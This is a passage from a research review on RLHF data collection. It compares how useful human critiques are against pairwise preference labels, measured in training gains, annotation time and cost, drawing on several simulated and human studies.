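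Three comments performed about as well as six comparisons, a rate of about two comparisons per comment. In a second version with ten articles per round, the decision maker wrote ten comments and again performed roughly as well as with six comparisons, so the rate was only 0.6. Each comparison was between combinations of settings, so a person would have had to read summaries of several articles to make it. The rates would be higher if a comparison counted as one label per article, but the experiment still provides no support for applying the figure of 8 to 16 to summaries.

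Even this result may overstate what the comments contributed. The model that turned them into pairwise labels was also given a human-written reference summary of each article. Measures of word overlap with that reference carried 70% of the weight in the formula for the decision maker's preferences, before a penalty for unfinished summaries. The model could therefore have labelled many pairs correctly without using the comments. Running the system with the comments removed would show how much they added.

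### Equal numbers of critiques and preferences

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest to a controlled comparison between critiques and preference labels. They collected feedback from GPT-3.5 on answers by Vicuna-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. The data covered 30,000 prompts, split equally between question answering, dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. For each prompt, they obtained three kinds of feedback:

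- a critique, which Vicuna-7B then used to rewrite its own answer;
- a refinement, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote the answer itself;
- a preference between two answers by Vicuna-7B.

The researchers converted all the feedback into preference pairs. For critiques and refinements, they assumed that the rewritten answer was better than the original. They then trained models both by reinforcement learning with a reward model and by direct preference optimization. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 3,000 new prompts from 1 to 5.

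| Feedback used | Reinforcement learning | Direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Critiques | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Refinements | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| Preferences | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| One kind per prompt, chosen at random | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three kinds for every prompt | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| One kind per prompt, chosen by uncertainty | 3.96 | 4.16 |

With equal numbers of labels, preferences did better on average than critiques under both training methods, so the exchange rate was below 1. The 2023 experiment with human annotators had the same outcome. In the simulated experiment, both groups used the same training algorithms and produced one answer at test time, which removes two of the main objections to the human experiment.

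The results differed by task, which the average does not show. With direct preference optimization, critiques scored slightly higher than preferences on question answering (3.83 against 3.70), about the same on dialogue, and much lower on summaries (3.67 against 4.11). With reinforcement learning, preferences scored higher on all three tasks.

Vicuna-7B's weakness as a refiner may not explain the problem, since GPT-3.5's own refinements did no better on average than those Vicuna-7B wrote from the critiques. Another possible explanation is that the reward model learned to recognize rewritten text. The reward model trained on critiques chose correctly in 86.5% of test pairs, compared with 73.5% for the one trained on preferences, yet it led to worse answers. The test covered all three kinds of pairs, apparently in equal numbers. If so, two thirds of them compared a rewrite with an original,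 and a reward model could do well on those just by detecting signs of rewriting.

This might also explain why training on all three kinds of feedback did worse than training on preferences alone, despite using three times as many labels.

### Choosing the label to suit the prompt

The best method in the study chose the kind of feedback for each prompt by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. Yu and colleagues first estimated the information gain from each kind of feedback on 500 other prompts. Based on these estimates, they used critiques for the third of prompts with the lowest perplexity, refinements for the middle third, and preferences for the highest third. The total number of labels was the same as when they used only one kind of feedback.

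The researchers' explanation is that Vicuna-7B could use advice about easy prompts but not about hard ones. Its answers to hard prompts also varied more in quality, which made a preference between two of them more useful. When the researchers reversed the assignment, using preferences for the easy prompts and critiques for the hard ones, the score from a separate reward model fell from 1.01 to 0.67 with direct preference optimization. The same numbers of critiques and preferences can therefore be much more or less useful depending on which outputs they describe.

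However, uncertainty largely coincided with the type of task. Of the 10,000 summarization prompts, 9,198 were in the highest third for uncertainty and only 12 in the lowest. The method therefore collected mostly preferences for summaries, critiques for dialogue and refinements for question answering. Assigning one kind of feedback to each task scored 0.87, lower than the method based on uncertainty but higher than using any single kind for every task. The rule may partly reflect Vicuna-7B's weakness at revising summaries, and a stronger refiner could change it.

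Six researchers also judged some of these models by comparing their answers to 300 prompts. With reinforcement learning, the mixed method won 34% of comparisons against preferences alone and lost 18%, and the rest were ties. With direct preference optimization, it won 51% and lost 19%. This suggests that the benefit of mixing labels isn't just a quirk of the model judges. People did not compare the critique group with the preference group, so the main result for critiques depends on automatic scores.

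### What the simulated annotator knows

The results above would apply to people only if their critiques were about as informative as a model's. *ELABORATION* (2025), a study of programming help, used o1-mini to simulate both a student and a teacher giving feedback on another model's programs. The student relied on its own knowledge, while the teacher could consult the study's full dataset. The teacher's feedback was more specific and led to larger improvements. A researcher could therefore raise the apparent value of a critique just by giving the simulated annotator more information.

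Kobalczyk and colleagues' decision maker had a similar advantage, since it was given exact scores and a description of its own preferences. Most people don't know their preferences that precisely. The Claude experts had no such formula, but their instructions specified some tastes, including a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings in stories.

A simulated annotator's critiques may also reflect its judgments more closely than a person's do. Claude Opus wrote each critique before using it to decide on a score, so the critique probably contained the reasons for the score. A person may form a judgment first and find reasons afterwards, as Wu's experiment with switched responses suggests. Claude's scores also determined how much of the performance gap a method had recovered, so a method could succeed by matching Claude's taste even if human readers didn't like the stories any better.

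### How closely simulated critiques match real ones

Few studies check simulated annotators directly against people. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of how coding agents learn from corrections, compared a simulated user with five AI researchers at 357 moments when a researcher had corrected the agent and 433 similar moments when the researcher had not. At the moments of correction, the simulated user's feedback recovered the preference behind the researcher's complaint 66.8% of the time. This is accurate enough to be useful, but an experiment that relied on the simulated user would miss or misstate the preferences behind about a third of these researchers' corrections.

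Real users also decide whether to comment at all. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) proposes measuring, on 4,000 conversations, whether a simulated user criticizes the model at the same points as the real one. In the experiments on label efficiency, the annotator always gives feedback when asked. A system that waits for users to volunteer criticism would receive fewer critiques, probably concentrated on faults that users find especially annoying.

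A model's 10,000th critique can also be as thorough as its first, whereas a person writing thousands would probably start to repeat complaints or leave out details. The Claude experts were told to describe each story's strengths and weaknesses in detail, with specific examples, while paid annotators in the 2023 summarization experiment wrote about 20 tokens on average. Counting each critique as one label ignores how much work went into it, and simulated critiques take no human time to write.

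### Errors in simulated comparisons

Simulations can also favour comparisons unrealistically, because comparisons calculated from exact scores contain no mistakes, while human comparisons often do. *DxHF* (2025) simulates comparisons more realistically. A language model scores the helpfulness of two texts between 0 and 1. The simulated annotator then chooses between them with Bradley-Terry probabilities, where a rationality coefficient, β, multiplies the gap between the scores. If the scores differ by 0.2, the annotator picks the higher-scoring text 73% of the time when β is 5 and 98% of the time when β is 20. When β is 0, the choice is random.

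Such errors could greatly change the exchange rate between messages and comparisons. If human comparisons were right 81% of the time, it could take about 27 of them to provide as much information as eight perfect ones. Kobalczyk and colleagues' figure might therefore be too low for real annotators, unless human messages were also much less informative than Llama's.

Critiques have no single noise setting like β, because they can be vague, mistaken, incomplete or about something unimportant. Researchers could still approximate a paid annotator by hiding the exact scores from the simulated annotator, limiting it to one complaint of about 20 tokens, and replacing some complaints with plausible but wrong ones. Varying these conditions alongside β would show whether critiques keep their advantage when both kinds of label are as imperfect as people's.

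## Annotation time and cost

Simulations can't measure how long people take to write critiques. A critique that takes r times as long as a comparison saves annotation time only if it replaces more than r comparisons. Researchers who timed people have reported values of r from 0.9 to 6.5.

### How long people take

Scheurer and colleagues timed annotators on the 200-post development set of their 2023 summarization dataset. Choosing the better of two short summaries took 61.5 ± 5.3 seconds on average. Writing a critique of a third summary took 182.5 ± 6.3 seconds, and writing an ideal summary took 195.5 ± 6.1 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues used much longer answers to difficult questions about a source document. Their annotators took 419 seconds to compare two answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked passages and ticked reasons.

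*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study on predicting how a particular person will judge a pair of outputs, recorded spoken reasons from 32 professional annotators. The annotators read short conversations and chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies or, in a separate set, the more harmless. They then watched a replay of their clicks and mouse movements and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of the replies, and why they made their choice.

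Critiques were quicker than comparisons in only one study, which involved robots. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work of Yang and colleagues on comments such as "move farther from the stove". People took 11.3% less time to type a comment on one recording of the robot than to choose between two.

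| Material | Time for a comparison | Task with a critique | Time for that task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries | 61.5 s | Type a critique of another summary | 182.5 s | 3.0 |
| Long answers | 419 s | Compare, mark passages and tick reasons | 455 s | 1.1 |
| Chatbot replies (helpful) | 57 s | Compare and explain aloud | 333 s | 5.8 |
| Chatbot replies (harmless) | 56 s | Compare and explain aloud | 365 s | 6.5 |
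| Robot recordings | – | Type a comment on one recording | 11.3% less | 0.9 |

For summaries and robots, annotators gave a critique instead of a comparison, so the ratio is r in the break-even rule. For long answers and chatbot replies, they made a comparison and also gave their reasons, so the ratio can hardly fall below 1, but the developer gets both labels.

The researchers also cleaned their timings differently. Scheurer and colleagues discarded times under 20 seconds and over 420 seconds. The lower limit probably removed mostly quick comparisons and the upper one mostly slow critiques, so the true ratio may be somewhat above 3. In the other study, He and colleagues subtracted every pause of more than 30 seconds from the judgment times, although annotators may have been thinking during those pauses. They timed the explanations by the length of the recordings. Their ratio is therefore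 more likely to be too high than too low.

### Reading, deciding and expressing

Most of the disagreement between these studies disappears if one splits the annotator's time into parts. Let S be the time to read the prompt and any source document, O the time to read one output, and D the time to decide what to think of it. Let E be the time to express a criticism, including the time to work out what to say. Clicking on the better of two outputs takes almost no time. Then

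comparison = S + 2O + D

critique alone = S + O + D + E

comparison with critique = S + 2O + D + E.

The ratio for a critique alone is therefore

r = (S + O + D + E) / (S + 2O + D).

The table shows three invented cases in which deciding always takes 20 seconds and expressing a criticism always takes 120.

| Material | Comparison | Critique alone | Comparison with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short post, short outputs (S = 30, O = 6) | 62 s | 176 s (ratio 2.8) | 182 s (ratio 2.9) |
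| Long source, medium outputs (S = 300, O = 50) | 420 s | 490 s (ratio 1.2) | 540 s (ratio 1.3) |
| Short prompt, long outputs (S = 10, O = 300) | 630 s | 450 s (ratio 0.7) | 750 s (ratio 1.2) |

When the source takes most of the time, both ratios approach 1, because the annotator has to read it for any type of label. When the outputs take most of the time, a critique alone takes less time than a comparison, and r approaches one half, because a comparison requires reading two outputs instead of one. The robot study is a mild case of this, because watching a second recording took longer than typing a sentence. Hirota and colleagues add that people hesitated over pairs of nearly equal recordings, which increases D for comparisons only.

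The invented figures use a fixed E. In practice, long outputs usually have more faults than short ones, so annotators will need longer if they must name the worst fault, but not if they may name any fault.

Annotators also reread some text and skip some. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 prompts and response pairs and had 300 crowdworkers reveal it with the mouse as they read. The average item had 356 words. In 54% of trials, the annotator went back to a part of the text after moving on, most often to the response they eventually chose. Annotators also tended to skip the later parts of responses. A comparison can therefore take more than 2O if people reread, or less if they skim.

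De Langis and colleagues found that annotators agreed less when they spent longer reading, probably because people take longer over pairs that are hard to tell apart. Developers who pay by the hour therefore tend to pay more for less reliable labels.

### What the extra time goes on

The critiques of summaries averaged about 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words, which take about 23 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. But a critique took 121 seconds longer than a comparison. Most of the difference must have come from checking the summary against the post and deciding which fault mattered most, so dictation would have saved little time.

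The measured critique time may be too low because the annotators compared two summaries before they criticized the third. If the time recorded for the comparison included the first reading of the post, the 182.5 seconds recorded for the critique exclude most of that reading. Annotators who only wrote critiques would then need longer, and r would be greater than 3.

Annotators took only 13 seconds longer to write an ideal summary than a critique, about one and a half standard errors. Scheurer and colleagues expected critiques to be quicker because criticizing a text is usually easier than writing a good one, but the saving was small for summaries of at most 48 tokens. Training on either kind of data gave similar results, so for short summaries a developer saves little time by asking for critiques instead of ideal summaries. The saving would be much larger for a report of several pages, because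 the time to write a report grows with its length much faster than the time to name one fault in it.

For the long answers, by contrast, marking added surprisingly little time. On average, annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each, or about 40 ticks in 36 extra seconds. That is too fast for the marking to be purely additional work, so it probably replaced some of the thinking they would otherwise have done before choosing. CH-Wang and colleagues' explanation is that comparing two demanding answers already requires reasons, and that older research had found that writing such reasons down adds little work. The mushroom experiment by Peng and colleagues also found no significant extra time for descriptions.

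Spoken reasons took five minutes largely because He and colleagues had annotators go through a replay of the whole task and comment on three separate stages. Asking for only the most important reason would have taken a fraction of the time and been less tiring. The explanations demanded so much effort that He and colleagues let annotators stop after every ten items, and averages of time per item don't include such breaks.

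### What 253 hours would buy

Critiques of short summaries took an average of 182.5 seconds each, so 5,000 of them take about 253 hours. In that time, the annotators could have made about 14,800 comparisons, so each critique has to replace about three comparisons to be as efficient per hour of annotation. Given the error in both average times, the number of comparisons could be anywhere from 12,000 to 17,500.

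The complete systems that Scheurer and colleagues built fell far short of this, since the one using 5,000 comparisons beat the one using 5,000 critiques. But the preference-based system needed 64 samples per summary, so the published curves can't show how many comparisons a critique replaces when both systems use the same amount of computation per summary.

The curves also end too early to show whether a developer who already has 5,000 comparisons and can pay for another 253 hours of annotation should buy critiques or more comparisons. Those hours would cover 5,000 critiques, which raised the win rate of best-of-64 sampling by 5.7 points in the experiment, or 14,800 more comparisons, for a total of 19,800. Nobody trained a reward model on that many of the new comparisons.

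Extrapolation suggests that the extra comparisons could help more than the critiques or much less. Between 1,000 and 5,000 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 73.4% on the validation set, but only from 68.5% to 69.5% on the smaller development set. If accuracy keeps rising by the same amount each time the data grow fivefold, 19,800 comparisons would bring it to about 79% on the validation set and 70% on the development set. Under the normal model used earlier for best-of-64 sampling, the selected summary would improve by about 0.3 standard deviations in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The 5.7 points from critiques correspond to roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

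An experiment to settle this would fix annotator hours in advance, with one group spending 250 hours on critiques and another spending 250 hours on comparisons. Each resulting model would write one summary per post. The experiment could use existing methods and would only need about three times as many comparisons as the 2023 study collected.

### Time and learning in the same study

A small user study of the robot system produced evidence of this kind. The robot arm had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall while keeping away from a pan on the stove. Ten people each gave 20 comments and 20 comparisons, half starting with comments and half with comparisons. After every five answers, the system showed the recording that its reward model ranked highest, and the participant rated it from 1 to 5.

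Ratings during the experiment were significantly higher with comments. In a survey afterwards, comments scored 23.9% higher on average, but these scores covered impressions such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much people trusted it. Nine of the ten participants found comments time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. Eight found comparisons convenient, and six found comments convenient.

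Comments did better than comparisons with an equal number of labels and also took less time, so they were more efficient by both measures in this study. Participants could have given 22 or 23 comments in the time they needed for 20 comparisons. Hirota and colleagues expect a larger advantage if people could speak instead of typing, since several participants wrote long sentences.

The 11.3% difference could easily be chance, because only ten people took part and the time per comment varied more than the time per comparison. The same people had just used comments to improve the robot's movements in another study, so they had practised commenting but not comparing. The comments were also unusually easy to interpret, because the researchers had built the training data around three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan, and its success with the spoon. The time per query excludes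 the work of preparing the system, which took 321 recordings and almost 500 sentences.

A later study with ten participants tested whether the system could save time by choosing which recording to show next. Survey scores rose by 8.3%, but the ratings of the robot's behaviour didn't improve significantly. The system had only 32 recordings to choose from and showed 20 of them, so even a random choice covered most of the set.

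In robot experiments by Torne and colleagues, people compared pairs of recordings on criteria they named themselves. Annotators used 41 criteria for the toast task and made about five judgments per pair. Each judgment took about 50% less time than a single overall preference, because people watched the two recordings only once for all the judgments. At that rate, making five judgments on a pair takes about 2.5 times as long as giving one overall preference.

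In the simulated tasks, a comparison group with the same annotation time would therefore fall between the two groups tested, one with the same number of pairs and the other with the same number of judgments. Named criteria would very likely still give better results at placing the nut. Their lead at moving objects into containers would be between 5 and 11 points, which is too small to be sure of with three runs per method.

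In the experiment on marked passages, marking added 9% to the annotation time. Without it, annotators could have compared about 300 pairs in the same time instead of 277. So few additional comparisons are unlikely to have closed the gap in the human ratings. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per training pair, because one session yields about ten pairs. But they caution against simply counting pairs, and the extra pairs added little in training.

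Spoken reasons cost much more and improved accuracy less. He et al. gave language models one to eight examples of a person's past judgments and asked them to predict the person's next choice, with "neutral" as a third option. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and all numbers of examples.

| Content of each example | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
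| Judgment only | 48.9% | 50.1% | about 1 minute |
| Judgment and record of clicks and mouse movements | 45.7% | 49.2% | about 1 minute |
| Judgment and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% | about 6 minutes |

Writing the reasons for one judgment took about as long as making five more judgments. Averaged over all kinds of example, going from one example to four raised accuracy by 5.6 points for harmlessness and 2.8 points for helpfulness, while going from four to eight added almost nothing. An annotator's first few minutes were therefore probably better used for more judgments, at least for harmlessness. After about four judgments, reasons could still help these models, while more judgments barely did. However, the models only read the examples in a prompt, and a model trained on thousands of judgments would not stop improving after four.

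The record of clicks took no annotator time to collect, but it made the predictions worse.

### Pay

Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their dataset and on human judgments of their models. At the measured speeds, the 5,000 training posts alone took about 610 hours to annotate, so the cost can't have been much more than $66 an hour, including the labelling company's share. The table divides the full $40,000 by these hours, so its cost for each kind of label is an upper estimate.

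| Label | Time for 5,000 | Highest plausible cost of 5,000 | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 85 hours | $5,600 | $1.12 |
| Critique | 253 hours | $16,600 | $3.32 |
| Ideal summary | 272 hours | $17,800 | $3.56 |

Crowdworkers can be much cheaper. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or 30 cents per comparison. Ten comparisons contained 3,000 to 3,500 words, which take about 13 to 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Workers who read all of them and the tutorial probably earned less than $15 an hour.

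Hourly pay has no effect on the break-even point if the same people could provide either label, because it multiplies both sides. It matters a great deal if critiques require more qualified people. When annotators who write critiques earn w₁ an hour and annotators who compare earn w₂, critiques save money on annotation only if

k > r · w₁ / w₂.

If r = 3 and the wage is $66 for critiques and $15 for comparisons, one critique would have to replace more than 13 comparisons to break even. This is an extreme case. For medical advice or difficult code, a crowdworker may be unable to tell which of two answers is better, so the developer would need experts for both kinds of label.

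Expertise can also change r. A specialist who spends 20 minutes checking a proof has already spent most of the time needed for either a preference label or a critique, and writing "the second step assumes what it sets out to prove" takes only a few more seconds. By the model above, the case for asking experts to write down their reasons is strongest where their reading time is longest and their pay is highest.

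### Computation and quality control

The refiner adds little to the price of a critique. The 2023 procedure made 30 language model calls per critique, five to write refinements and 25 to score them. If each call processes 500 tokens, the total of 15,000 tokens would cost 1.5 cents at $1 per million tokens and 30 cents at $20 per million, which is small compared with the several dollars paid to the annotator. CH-Wang and colleagues also describe the time and money they spent on language model calls as negligible compared with the annotation.

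Computation can matter more after training. By the estimate above, 5,000 critiques cost at most $11,000 more than 5,000 comparisons. If best-of-64 sampling adds one cent to the cost of each summary, it would cancel the preference-based system's savings within 1.1 million summaries, which a popular service might produce in a day. A small project that needs 10,000 summaries would spend only $100 on the extra samples. A developer could also avoid the recurring cost by training the model to imitate its own best samples, as Xu, Ung and colleagues did in their dialogue study, though this might reduce quality.

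Critiques are harder to check than comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues could test their annotators' comparisons by counting how often the answers matched their own on ten posts, but they had to read samples of the written feedback before choosing the 31 annotators, and they kept revising the instructions during the project. If a reviewer needs a minute to read a post, a summary and a critique, reviewing one critique in ten adds about 3% to the annotation time. Reviewing every critique adds a third and raises r from 3 to almost 4.

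The usual way to check comparisons is to repeat them. Both He et al. and de Langis et al. had three people judge every pair. Three comparisons of short summaries take 185 seconds in total, almost exactly as long as one critique. If each annotator is right 81% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 91% of the time. If a developer collects three votes per pair but doesn't check critiques, the two kinds of label take about the same time, so a critique only needs to be more useful than one well-checked comparison. But three annotators who judge three different pairs will usually improve a reward model more than three who judge the same pair, so the equal annotation time is not a reason to prefer critiques.

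### Comments that users write anyway

Chatbot users sometimes criticize a reply unprompted, for example by writing that it ignored half of the question. They read the reply for their own purposes, so the developer pays for neither the reading nor the writing. CH-Wang and colleagues point to earlier work that infers feedback from such reactions. They also suggest that users could mark passages in replies, which would provide more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

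*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* showed in tests that models can use real users' complaints. But it is often unclear what would have satisfied the user, which may be why the model that graded the revisions agreed poorly with human annotators.

A complaint may also reflect the request more than the reply. Someone who asks for a summary and then writes "shorter, please" may have changed their mind after reading a good one. Training the model on that comment would make its summaries too short for everyone else. Paid annotators work from instructions that define a good summary, and the developer can ask them to critique any output. Users comment only on replies to their own requests that they care enough to correct. Many dissatisfied users will leave without commenting, so silence is weak evidence that a reply was good.

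Time efficiency is not a useful measure for such comments because nobody is paid to write them, and the cost lies in finding and checking them. If one conversation in 20 contains a usable complaint and a language model can screen a conversation for a tenth of a cent, each usable complaint costs two cents to find. If half of what the model flags is useless, and a person paid $30 an hour spends a minute on each flagged comment, checking adds $1 per usable complaint. On these assumptions, a checked complaint costs $1.02, of which 98% is for the human check. This total is about a third of the highest plausible price of a critique in the 2023 dataset.
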